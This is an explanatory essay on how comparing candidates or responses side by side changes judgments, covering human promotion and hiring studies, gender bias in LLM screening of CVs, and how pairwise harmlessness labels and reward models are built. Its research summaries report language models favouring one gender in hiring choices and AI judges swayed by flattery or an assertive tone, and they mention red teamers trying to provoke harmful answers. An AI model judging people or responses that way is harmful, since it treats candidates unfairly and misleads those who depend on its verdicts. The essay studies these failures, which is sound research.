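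Nobody assigned departments to one mode or the other, but candidates had little control over whether a colleague came up for promotion in the same year. The two groups were also similar in gender, race, publications and grants. These are good reasons to take the result seriously, although each group included only about 100 Black and Hispanic candidates. The effect on whether votes were unanimous was not significant. Masters-Waage and colleagues estimate that joint evaluation made Black and Hispanic candidates 16% more likely to win promotion, but they got this figure by tracing the effect through the department's vote. A direct test of the final decision found no significant effect.

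It is also unclear whether committees paid more attention to performance. Neither citation records nor grants predicted the votes, so members may have relied on their own reading of the candidates' work. They may not have discussed the candidates at the same meeting. The study found no effect of joint evaluation on the treatment of women, but there was no gender gap in the votes to begin with.

Professors didn't expect this result. In a survey of 285 who had served on promotion committees, 43% thought Black and Hispanic candidates would do better if committees judged them individually, and 17% thought they would do better in a group. The more common view is plausible, since a candidate's race may be more noticeable next to someone of another race.

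### Ratings that hide a stereotype

The employers in the hiring experiment bet on candidates. If they had instead rated each candidate from "poor" to "excellent", the same stereotype might not have shown up in the results, or might even have seemed to favour the other group.

People who hold a stereotype about a group tend to judge its members against what they expect of that group. The psychologists Monica Biernat and Melvin Manis call this *shifting standards*. It is category-bound normalization applied to people. Biernat Lab's *Stereotyping and Social Judgment* gives the example of a woman who seems more aggressive than a comparable man because people expect less aggression from women.

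Suppose a manager expects men to solve 11 sums and women to solve 9. If a man and a woman each solve 10, she has done better than the manager expected and he has done worse. The same belief could lead the manager to rate her higher and still expect him to do better next time.

In four studies in the early 1990s, Biernat and Manis found that stereotypes about competence, verbal ability and athletic ability influenced judgments more when people answered in units that mean the same for everyone, such as dollars of income, than when they answered in words such as "good". In a later experiment, people rated a father who failed to cook lunch as a better parent than a mother who failed in the same way, but favoured mothers when deciding custody.

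An organisation that rates people one at a time could therefore find no gap between men and women even if its managers expect men to perform better. Comparison doesn't necessarily solve this, since in research on race and social class, participants still shifted their standards when they judged both Black and White people. Using a common unit, such as a predicted test score, may reveal the stereotype better than adding a second person to compare.

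### Filling one place or several

Gender can also influence choices more when people consider candidates together. *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2020) reports six preregistered experiments with 3,509 people. Participants were more likely to pick someone whose gender would make a group more diverse when they chose several members than when they chose only one.

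This *isolated choice effect* depends on how many positions people fill at once, not on how many candidates they see. A company that compares five applicants for one job is using joint evaluation but making an isolated choice. If it fills five jobs this way, one after another, it may hire five men without anyone having considered the team's gender balance. Someone who fills all five jobs at once can see the imbalance and may correct it.

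In the hiring experiment, employers chose one person and earned money based on that person's score, so they had no reason to care about diversity. Chang and colleagues studied choices in which the make-up of the group could also matter. Their results don't contradict the hiring experiment, but they are a reason not to assume that evaluators pay less attention to gender when they consider people together.

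### Language models that compare CVs

Companies already use large language models to screen job applications. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, tested 22 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, using invented CVs for 70 professions. In the main experiment, Rozado gave each model a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked it to pick the better candidate. He then repeated the test with the names swapped.

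| What the models saw | Result |
|---|---|
| **Two CVs with names** | Chose the woman 56.9% of the time |
| **Two CVs with names and a line stating gender** | Chose the woman 58.9% of the time |
| **Two CVs with neutral labels in place of names** | Chose men and women equally often |
| **One CV with a name, to score from 1 to 10** | Scored women higher by 0.09 standard deviations |

An unbiased model would have chosen women half the time, because every CV appeared once with each gender. The models chose women 56.9% of the time, which means that in every 100 pairs, there were about 14 more where a model chose the woman both times than where it chose the man both times. All 22 models favoured women in the paired test, but none showed a significant preference when scoring CVs one at a time.

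Comparison seems to have created a bias here, or at least exposed one. But the response scale also changed. A score from 1 to 10 is coarse, so two good CVs might both get an 8, and a preference too slight to change either score can still decide the choice between them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), another study of bias in hiring models, reduces this problem by letting models declare a tie.

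The CVs in each pair were also closely matched, whereas the human employers always saw two different scores. When candidates are equally qualified, giving qualifications more weight can't separate them, so even a small weight on gender decides the choice. Comparison should therefore reduce the influence of stereotypes when evaluators have information about each person's performance that is relevant to the job and distinguishes the candidates. Otherwise, comparison may just give evaluators a reason to look for another difference.

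People can behave similarly when candidates are equally good. Orzel's *Yet More Academic Hiring* discusses a 2015 experiment in which 363 American faculty members assessed hypothetical applicants for junior professorships and preferred women to identically qualified men by about two to one.

The evidence is more mixed when candidates are not equally qualified. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 invented profiles of freelance programmers against 16 projects. The profiles varied in skills, experience, price, education and reputation, and in whether the name suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. Names had very little effect on the average score. When the model ranked profiles in groups of three, matching skills became by far the most important feature, but names and education also mattered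 more than before, and experience and reputation mattered less.

Comparison thus seems to have increased the influence of both a relevant feature and an irrelevant one. Hoffmann and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. The prompt they print for the ranking task asks for a score instead of a ranking, so it is hard to know exactly what the model did. They also express each feature's weight as a share of the total, so the share for names could rise partly because the weight on experience fell.

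Scoring candidates one at a time does not guarantee equal treatment either. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large experiment by Jiafu An and colleagues in which five leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men when qualifications were identical. According to Rozado, the bias towards women in that experiment appeared in the models' scores. *FAIRE* (2025), by contrast, found that gender differences in scores were small and inconsistent across professions and models.

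Comparing people in pairs also introduces a bias based on the order in which they appear. The models Rozado tested picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time, a larger effect than that of gender. Showing each pair in both orders can cancel the order bias on average, but it doesn't remove a preference for one gender.

A model's preference may also depend on whether it is asked to pick the better or the worse of two people. For *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), Rozado had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in a wider range of situations. When selection was desirable, as with a promotion or a loan, they chose the woman 56.4% of the time. If they had consistently favoured women, they should have chosen men about as often for layoffs, evictions and other unwelcome outcomes, but they chose men only 51.3% of the time, close to an even split. The two sets of situations used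 different documents, so the comparison isn't exact.

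## What a pairwise harmlessness label records

In Rozado's experiments, models that favoured women for promotions and loans showed a much weaker preference when choosing whom to lay off or evict. Raters who compare two responses for harm can also pick either the less harmful one or the more harmful one. In a well-known set of labels that Anthropic collected in 2022, they picked the more harmful one.

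### Picking the more harmful response

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model and saw two possible responses at each of the model's turns. Some asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful and honest response. Others did *red teaming*, which means trying to make a model misbehave. They might ask for help planning a bank robbery, pick the more harmful response, and continue the conversation from there. Anthropic mostly let them decide what counted as harmful.

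Workers could show how strongly they preferred a response, but Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. The final label therefore recorded only which response was worse. A pair in which one response was clearly ruder counted as much as a pair in which one response gave real help with a robbery and the other refused. The main dataset contained about 42,000 red-team comparisons.

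Anthropic asked red teamers to pick the more harmful of two responses, then treated the other as the better one when training a harmless model. It also tried asking them to pick the less harmful response, but some found this confusing because they were trying to provoke harm at the same time. Continuing each conversation from the more harmful response made the conversations steadily worse, so the data contained few good responses to someone who kept pressing for help with a crime. Bai and colleagues think this made it hard for their models to learn to explain what was wrong with a request instead of just refusing it.

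The labels were also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### Newer ways of judging harm

Many harmlessness labels now come from models. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but had a model compare responses for harmlessness, using written principles. Instructions to a model can also specify how to weigh harmlessness against helpfulness. One prompt in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) has the model choose the more harmless response and consider helpfulness only if the two are equally harmless. Human labels are still used too, as in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), where the safety reward model was trained on pairs that expert annotators had judged for safety violations.

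Other developers rate responses for harm one at a time. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used both formats. It trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that another of its models had judged. It trained its safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled "safe" or "unsafe" based on written guidelines.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the finer scale OpenAI used for GPT-5. A reward model applies a written policy for the relevant category of harm, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and gives each response a safety score from 0 (a severe violation) to 1 (full compliance). A second score from 0 to 1 measures helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two. A response with a safety score of 0 therefore gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is.

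Developers also use absolute measures to test finished models. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A company can test models this way and still train them on pairs, so such results don't show which kind of label it used in training.

A pairwise label can also come from scoring two responses separately. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), automated raters score each response from 0 to 1 against a set of safety rules, and the response with the higher total becomes the "preferred" one. The resulting label looks the same as one from joint evaluation, so anyone who wants to know how evaluation mode affected a dataset has to find out how its labels were made.

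### From labels to scores

Developers usually turn pairwise labels into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952. The probability that a rater prefers response *a* to response *b*, given prompt *x*, is

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, the probability is 50%. A gap of 2 points makes it 88%, and a gap of 4 makes it 98%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

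Only the gap between the two scores affects the probability. If a developer adds a constant *c* to every score for one prompt, it cancels out:

[r(x, a) + c] − [r(x, b) + c] = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

The constant can be any size, and it can differ from one prompt to the next. The table shows two imaginary reward models. The second gives the same scores as the first, except that it adds 6 to both responses to the first request. All the numbers are illustrative:

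| | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| **Request for help threatening a neighbour: response A** | 1 | 7 |
| **Request for help threatening a neighbour: response B** | −1 | 5 |
| **Request for help hiding income from tax: response C** | 3 | 3 |
| **Request for help hiding income from tax: response D** | 0 | 0 |
| **Probability that a rater prefers A to B** | 88% | 88% |
| **Probability that a rater prefers C to D** | 95% | 95% |

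The first model ranks C above everything else, while the second ranks even B above C. But the two models predict the same probability for every label, so collecting more labels of the same kind couldn't show which model is right. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value. Bai and colleagues likewise call their scores "not directly meaningful" and compare only the differences between them.

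The gap in scores reflects how reliably raters prefer one response, not necessarily how much worse they think the other is. Suppose 99% of raters say that a response with a swear word is worse than the same response without it, but only 80% can tell which of two wrong drug doses is more dangerous. The formula gives a gap of 4.6 points for the swear word and 1.4 for the drug doses, although a wrong dose could kill someone.

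### When both responses are unacceptable

Someone who has to pick one of two options may approve of neither, as in the trolley experiments, and a pairwise harmlessness label can't show this.

In Meta's 2023 report on *Llama 2*, annotators chose between two responses and also recorded whether each one was safe. Only the preferred response was safe in 18% of the pairs, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. So in 82% of pairs, the preference alone couldn't show whether the chosen response was safe. The annotators deliberately wrote difficult prompts for a 2023 model, so the share of pairs with two unsafe responses may well be lower for newer models.

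*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) describes a similar problem with clinical AI. Some of the models that did best in blinded pairwise comparisons still had negative average ratings for harmlessness and accuracy, on scales where −1 and −2 meant materially misleading or clinically unsafe content. Part of the mismatch could be because the comparisons measured preference rather than harmlessness alone, and because not every model faced the same cases. Still, being the most preferred model does not establish that a model is safe.

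Raters can sometimes object to both responses, but the objection may never reach the reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) let annotators answer "Neither response is valid" when both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless, then left those answers out of the training data. In its helpfulness task, Anthropic told workers to choose a button near the middle if both responses had serious problems, and it discarded the weakest preferences. Both exclusions make sense if the goal is reliable rankings, but they also remove some of the best evidence about which responses nobody should accept.

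Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose training on these rejections instead. Raters can choose either response or reject both, and rejection always has a score of zero. If R is a response's score, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = e^R(A) / (1 + e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The 1 in the denominator represents the option to reject both. A constant no longer cancels out, as another illustrative example shows:

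| | A scores 1, B scores −1 | A scores −4, B scores −6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses A** | 67% | 2% |
| **Chooses B** | 9% | 0.2% |
| **Rejects both** | 24% | 98% |

Raters who choose a response favour A just as strongly in both columns. In the second column, however, raters nearly always reject both responses, which shows that neither is good enough.

Rho and Lee tested this on the common practice of generating several responses and using the one with the highest score. With ordinary pairwise training, an unacceptable response was selected more than twice as often when 32 responses were generated as when only 1 was. Their method cut these failures by 70% when they set it to withhold an answer unless a response scored high enough. The experiments used film-review sentiment, so it is unclear how large the benefit would be for harmful requests.

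### Harms that raters never compare

Both responses in a pair usually answer the same prompt, so the label doesn't record a comparison between different kinds of harm. Someone who judges responses A and B in the first table compares two ways of answering a request about threats, and never has to decide whether helping with a threat is worse than helping with tax evasion. In the punitive-damages experiment, people could compare different kinds of harm, and they awarded a poisoned child more money when they had just judged a financial case.

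One exception is a pair in which one response insults the user and the other gives dangerous instructions, so the rater has to compare two kinds of harm. But raters see such pairs only when the model happens to produce them, so this is not a systematic way to find out how people rank insults, fraud and violence.

Absolute ratings don't automatically solve this. Under OpenAI's method, two responses might both get a safety score of 0.5, one under the policy on privacy and the other under the policy on illicit wrongdoing. Whether the equal scores reflect equally serious violations depends on how consistently OpenAI wrote and applied the two policies. Legislators who set maximum fines for one area of law at a time face a similar problem.

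A reward model still gives every response a score, and it uses the same network for all prompts. If it learns from one set of conversations that insults lower a response's score, it will probably lower the scores of insulting responses elsewhere too. Its scores therefore provide some ordering of responses across prompts, even if no rater compared those responses. Bai and colleagues found evidence of this when they applied their reward model to a separate collection of conversations. Responses that other people had labelled harmful received significantly lower scores than the rest, although the responses came from different conversations.

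But an ordering that separates harmful responses from harmless ones may still rank the harms incorrectly. In the example about swear words and drug doses, a network that applied the same two gaps to new prompts would rank swearing as the more serious problem.

### Where the constant matters

Adding a constant to every score makes no difference when a system only has to choose among answers to one prompt. If it generates 16 responses and shows the user the highest-scoring one, adding 6 to all 16 scores doesn't change which response it shows. In principle, the constant also makes no difference when training a model to produce higher-scoring responses, because the model gets the extra 6 points whatever it answers.

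This can fail if developers multiply scores together, as in OpenAI's formula. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The rewards are 0 and 0.4, so the safe response wins. Adding 1 to both safety scores would change the rewards to 0.9 and 0.8, and the unsafe response would win. OpenAI's method therefore needs a safety score with a meaningful zero, which pairwise labels alone can't provide.

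A fixed safety threshold needs scores that mean the same thing across prompts. Meta's training system for Llama 2 treated a response as unsafe if its safety score fell below 0.15. On Meta's test data, 89% of the responses below that line were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues found that their best pairwise model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard test, while scores from their models trained on ratings mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. They recommend using scores from pairwise models only to rank responses to the same prompt.

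Filtering a dataset also requires comparing responses across prompts, since a developer who keeps the best 30% of all responses may keep four answers to one prompt and none to another. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how well reward models make these comparisons. Six models scored four responses to each of 378 prompts. Human annotators had already rated these responses for helpfulness, from 0 to 4.

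The 30% of responses with the highest scores had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then estimated each model's average score for each prompt from a separate set of responses and subtracted it from the model's scores. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the top 30% fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The scores must therefore have contained useful information about differences between prompts. This was true even of the three models trained only on pairs, for which the average fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points.

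So the undetermined constant is less of a problem in practice than the formula suggests. Meta also found that Llama 2's reward scores tracked human ratings on a 7-point scale fairly well, despite the pairwise training. But these orderings may not carry over to new data. In *Poolwise*, a threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of the dataset kept 26% to 35% in the other half. On a different dataset, the same threshold kept between 46% and 60% for five of the six models.

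Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models with and without the average human rating for each prompt. At the larger of two sizes, the model trained with these averages selected responses that were 0.12 points more helpful. The model trained without them was slightly more accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), so a developer who tested only that accuracy would have picked the worse model for filtering. But these differences are small, and a preliminary experiment found no sign that removing the prompt averages made the filtered data less useful for training a language model. All these results concern helpfulness and may not hold for harm.

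### Adding a safety label

A direct way to fix the zero point is to ask raters whether each response is safe. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers do this in *Safe RLHF*. Workers could label a response "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train a *cost model*, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. For each pair, training tries to minimise

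−log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s₁ × C(worse)) − log σ(s₂ × C(better))

where C is the cost, and s₁ and s₂ are +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is ordinary Bradley-Terry. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues describe this as comparing each response with an imaginary one on the boundary between safe and unsafe. If a safe response has a cost of −2, the model gives its label a probability of 88%. Adding 6 would reduce that to 2%, so the model can no longer shift the scores freely. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset, uses the same combination of labels.

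*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the comparisons can outweigh the safety labels. Ten responses to one prompt produce 45 pairs but only 10 safety labels, so the model may learn to give one of two harmless responses a high cost just because it ranked lower. The paper's examples include safe responses that the Safe RLHF model scored 0.80 and 0.70, high enough to count as unsafe. These examples show that the model makes mistakes, but the explanation is doubtful. The formula above has two label terms for every comparison, so the labels aren't outnumbered. The model can also rank two responses while scoring both as safe, for example with costs of −5 and −1.

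A bigger limitation is that the labels record only whether a response is safe or unsafe. A leaked phone number and instructions for a bomb could both count as unsafe, and neither the label nor a same-prompt comparison would show which is worse. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains one model both to classify responses and to order them by severity. The model identified the safer of two cases more accurately than the models it was tested against, which is not very surprising, since it was the only one explicitly trained to rank.

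### Combining ratings with comparisons

A developer who has ratings can convert them to pairwise labels by treating the higher-rated response as the preferred one. The labels don't record whether either response is acceptable, because they keep only the order of the ratings. Two responses that score 0.9 and 0.8 for safety produce the same label as two that score 0.2 and 0.1. Equal ratings produce no preference, even if the rater would prefer one response.

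Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that pairs made this way were comparatively poor training data for Bradley-Terry models, so they collected both kinds of judgment. Annotators saw two responses together, rated each from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and then said which they preferred and by how much. Even the "absolute" ratings therefore came from joint evaluation.

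They then trained a reward model on the helpfulness ratings and continued training it on the preferences. On a standard test of reward models, this combination scored 93.7%, compared with 93.0% for the best model trained on ratings alone and 92.7% for the best one trained on preferences alone. The gain is modest, and the test mainly measures whether a model can rank responses to the same prompt. The dataset excluded unsafe content, so the result doesn't show whether the combination would work equally well for judging harm.

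### Comparing responses to different prompts

Raters could instead compare responses to different prompts. In the first table, a rater might judge whether response A, about threatening a neighbour, is less harmful than response C, about hiding income. The first reward model gives a 12% chance that the rater prefers A, and the second gives 98%. Even a few such labels would help show which model is closer to the rater's view, because the extra 6 points no longer cancel out.

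*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that comparisons across prompts can produce better reward models than same-prompt comparisons, mainly when responses to the same prompt are too alike. This result concerns how well a model learns and doesn't show whether people can sensibly compare very different harms. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that the method assumes every response to every prompt can be placed on a single scale. Raters would also need to know whether to judge the response or the whole exchange, since a vague answer to a request for bomb instructions might seem worse than a detailed answer about tax just because the request was worse.

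Cross-prompt comparisons still wouldn't show which responses are acceptable. With enough of them, a developer could place all the responses on one scale, but adding the same constant to every score would leave all the labels equally likely. To set a cutoff for acceptable responses, the developer would need some responses labeled safe and some labeled unsafe.

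## Whether the two formats draw different standards from the same raters

Ratings and choices often conflict for the same responses. Raters may be weighing harms differently in the two formats, but ties, carelessness and differences between raters can produce conflicts even if nobody's standard has changed.

### What would show a change of standard

A convincing test would have these features:

- The same raters judge the same responses in every format, or chance decides who gets which format.
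- The researchers vary evaluation mode and response scale separately. This takes at least three formats: scoring one response alone, scoring two side by side, and choosing between two.
- Raters repeat each format, so that the researchers know how often people disagree with themselves.
- The disagreements lean towards a feature that the researchers can name, such as the number of people at risk.

To see why the repeats matter, suppose a rater thinks response A is slightly better than response B. The rater scores each response separately from 1 to 7, but the scores vary a little from one occasion to the next. A gets a 4, 5 or 6 with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, while for B the probabilities are 30%, 50% and 20%. The same rater sometimes chooses between the two and can call them equal. All these numbers are illustrative:

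| | A is better | Tie | B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate scores** | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| **Choice** | 56% | 10% | 34% |

The rater favours A in about 62% of the verdicts that aren't ties, whichever format they use, so their standard is the same in both. But if the errors are independent, the two formats agree only about a third of the time:

(0.39 × 0.56) + (0.37 × 0.10) + (0.24 × 0.34) = 0.34

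The two formats disagree the other 66% of the time. In 40% of cases only one format gives a tie, and in 27% the formats favour opposite responses. These figures don't show that the rater has two standards, because the rater would also often disagree with themselves if either format were repeated. Their separate scores would disagree with a second set 65% of the time, and their choices would disagree with repeated choices 56% of the time. With ties left out, the two formats contradict each other in 47% of cases, which is also how often each contradicts itself.

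There is a simple formula for the disagreement that repeats can't explain. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities of a given verdict in the two formats. Then

disagreement between formats − average disagreement within formats = ½ Σ (p − q)²

where the sum covers all three verdicts. In the example this comes to about 6 percentage points, mostly because separate scores tie more often. An excess can also arise because people are more careless in one format. If a rater picks A 90% of the time in one format and 60% in the other, with no ties, the excess is 9 points, although the rater favours A in both. So an excess isn't enough to show a new standard, and researchers also need to find out which features gained or lost weight.

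Much of the research on AI judges counts ties as disagreements. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, calls a judge inconsistent if it gives two responses the same score and then prefers one of them. This is a reasonable way to measure how much information a coarse scale loses, but a judge with a single, stable standard will often be counted as inconsistent. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings are poor at separating items of similar value. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), how often AI judges contradict themselves or disagree with people depends on how close the two responses are.

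### How often people contradict themselves about harm

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a person's harm ratings change when a request is reworded. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. When one person rated both requests in a pair, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

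In four other pairs, where one request was clearly more harmful, people scored the less harmful one as worse by more than 15 points in 8% of cases. These pairs aren't exact repeats because the wording changed, and people rated requests instead of responses. But the results suggest that ratings and choices would disagree fairly often about harm even if the format had no effect.

The errors may not cancel out either. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes harm judgments more permissive. Part of the relationship could come from the scale, though, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, if a study gives each format to different people, a difference in how carefully they work could look like a difference in standards.

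### Ratings and rankings from crowdworkers

Bansal, Dang and Grover made the best-known comparison of the two formats in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023). They hired 26 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Thirteen scored single responses from 1 to 7, and the other 13 compared pairs and could call the two responses equal. The 500 pairs were answers by Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, to a wide range of ordinary instructions. They told raters to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and to use their own judgment, so harm was only one of the criteria.

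Bansal and colleagues turned the scores into preferences by treating the response with the higher score as the preferred one:

| | Choice: first response | Choice: equal | Choice: second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores favour the first** | 13.1% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| **Scores are equal** | 12.4% | 13.3% | 15.1% |
| **Scores favour the second** | 6.4% | 9.3% | 14.2% |

The formats disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs, mostly because one produced a tie and the other did not (about 45% of all pairs). They favoured opposite responses in about 14% of all pairs, or about a third of those where neither format produced a tie.

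The two formats agreed on only 40.6% of pairs, while two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same totals would agree on about 33%. It's hard to say how much of the disagreement reflects a change of standard, because different people gave the ratings and the choices, and nobody repeated a format. Within the choice format, one worker's choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only the worker or only the majority said "equal".

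The way the researchers combined three workers' answers into each verdict could also have added to the disagreement. In a related analysis, Bansal and colleagues rounded the average score to the nearest whole number and picked a label at random if three workers gave three different answers to a comparison. If they did the same here, a response averaging 4.67 would have tied with one averaging 5.33. The rate of disagreement hardly changed when they used different sets of three workers, but random errors would also produce a steady rate.

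Other results suggest that part of the disagreement comes from pairs whose two responses were close in quality. The two responses' scores differed by an average of 1.58 points when both formats favoured the same response, but by 1.28 points when they favoured different ones. The workers making choices were also more divided over pairs where the formats favoured different responses.

The researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the rater, using 42,000 pairs. Its ratings and choices disagreed 58% of the time, but they favoured opposite responses in only 9% of pairs. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and choices disagreed 50% of the time. These results are harder to interpret because the researchers told GPT-3.5 to think step by step when rating but to print only its answer when choosing. They also recorded a tie if the model changed its choice when the responses swapped places,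 so some of its "equal" verdicts reflect sensitivity to order.

### Scoring two responses together

In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues report a test that comes closer to isolating the effect of judging responses together rather than alone. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for both responses in a pair at once and compared them with the scores given to single responses. The two sets of scores implied different preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons.

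Because the scale was the same, the difference between choosing and rating can't explain this. The researchers suggest that raters focus on different qualities when they see two responses. But they don't say whether people or a model gave the new scores, how many of the disagreements were ties, or how often single scores would disagree with a second set of single scores. In the example above, single scores disagreed with each other 65% of the time even though the rater's standard never changed. So the 58% could come from comparing the responses or from ordinary inconsistency.

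### What the raters said

To find out why the formats disagreed, Bansal and colleagues asked other raters to explain their answers for 50 instructions. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with strict rules on length and structure. The first response was a plain question about who was better at peeling oranges. The second was a little story that broke most of the rules and included the answer.

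Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the story to the plain question. One found the question "kind of boring in comparison", and the other thought the story made more sense. People who saw only one response rated the story 2, 1 and 2 out of 7, mainly because it broke the rules, and the plain question 4, 4 and 5. In this case, comparison seems to have favoured the more entertaining response over the one that followed the instructions better.

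The paper describes this pattern inconsistently. According to its abstract, people rated denser responses higher but cared more about accuracy when comparing. Its discussion of the peeling example reports nearly the opposite, with people preferring the denser response when comparing and penalising it when rating. In another example, both responses were decent, and the raters differed over small points such as whether a question sounded natural. The paper doesn't count how often raters mentioned each feature, so these examples can suggest hypotheses but can't show that comparison generally moves people towards style or accuracy.

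Another experiment gives better evidence that the formats differ systematically. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. They used each model to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca, then had people judge the selected responses against those from an older OpenAI model.

| Improvement over an ordinary Alpaca response | People judged by choosing | People judged by rating |
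|---|---|---|
| **Reward model trained on ratings** | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| **Reward model trained on choices** | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The improvement is in the percentage of comparisons won. Training on choices looked much better than training on ratings when people evaluated the results by choosing, but not when they evaluated them by rating. Random errors in the training labels wouldn't readily explain why the ranking of the two reward models depends on how people evaluate them. The evidence from people is somewhat limited, because the difference in the ratings column is less than a percentage point and there were only 553 test instructions. With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, each training format did better when the evaluation used the same format, and this also held for a different kind of reward model. Evaluators therefore seem to favor somewhat different qualities in each format,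 but the experiment doesn't identify those qualities or test harm separately.

### Distracting features and AI raters

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) did name the features in advance. They tested whether AI raters give too much weight to an assertive tone, long and elaborate wording, or flattery. They used four open models as raters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen.

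In the main experiment, each model judged pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of conversations on subjects such as writing and mathematics. Another model then rewrote the losing response to add one of the distracting features, with instructions to leave its facts and errors unchanged. If the judge now preferred the rewritten response, its verdict had flipped. In a separate experiment, the models judged whether responses followed formatting instructions. Both responses in each pair followed all of them, so the correct verdict was a tie.

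| AI rater | Flipped: absolute | Flipped: pairwise | Correct ties: absolute | Correct ties: pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2, 3B** | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| **Llama 3.3, 70B** | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| **Qwen2.5, 3B** | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| **Qwen2.5, 72B** | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, the distracting features flipped about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of absolute ones. The three features had almost equal effects. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that comparison amplifies small and often unimportant differences, such as tone.

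Some of this gap may arise because the response scale is coarse, as with the models that scored CVs. A slightly more confident tone may decide a choice without moving a score from 5 to 6, and these models hardly ever called a tie, although they were allowed to. The experiment also had no neutral rewrite, so some verdicts might have flipped even if a response had been reworded without becoming more assertive, wordy or flattering.

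A stronger result comes from pairs in which one response really was worse, because it broke at least one of the three formatting instructions while the other followed them all. Without any distraction, the larger models usually identified the better response in both formats. When the worse response had an assertive tone, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of absolute scores barely changed. The coarse scale can't easily explain this, because the scores were fine enough to separate the two responses. This is good evidence that these models gave tone more weight relative to the instructions when choosing than when scoring. It doesn't show whether the cause was seeing two responses or having to choose between them, since nobody asked the models to score the two side by side.

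Tripathi and colleagues also looked for circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. They found them in 10.8% of samples for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Scores can't be circular because numbers always have an order, so this kind of inconsistency can only count against comparisons.

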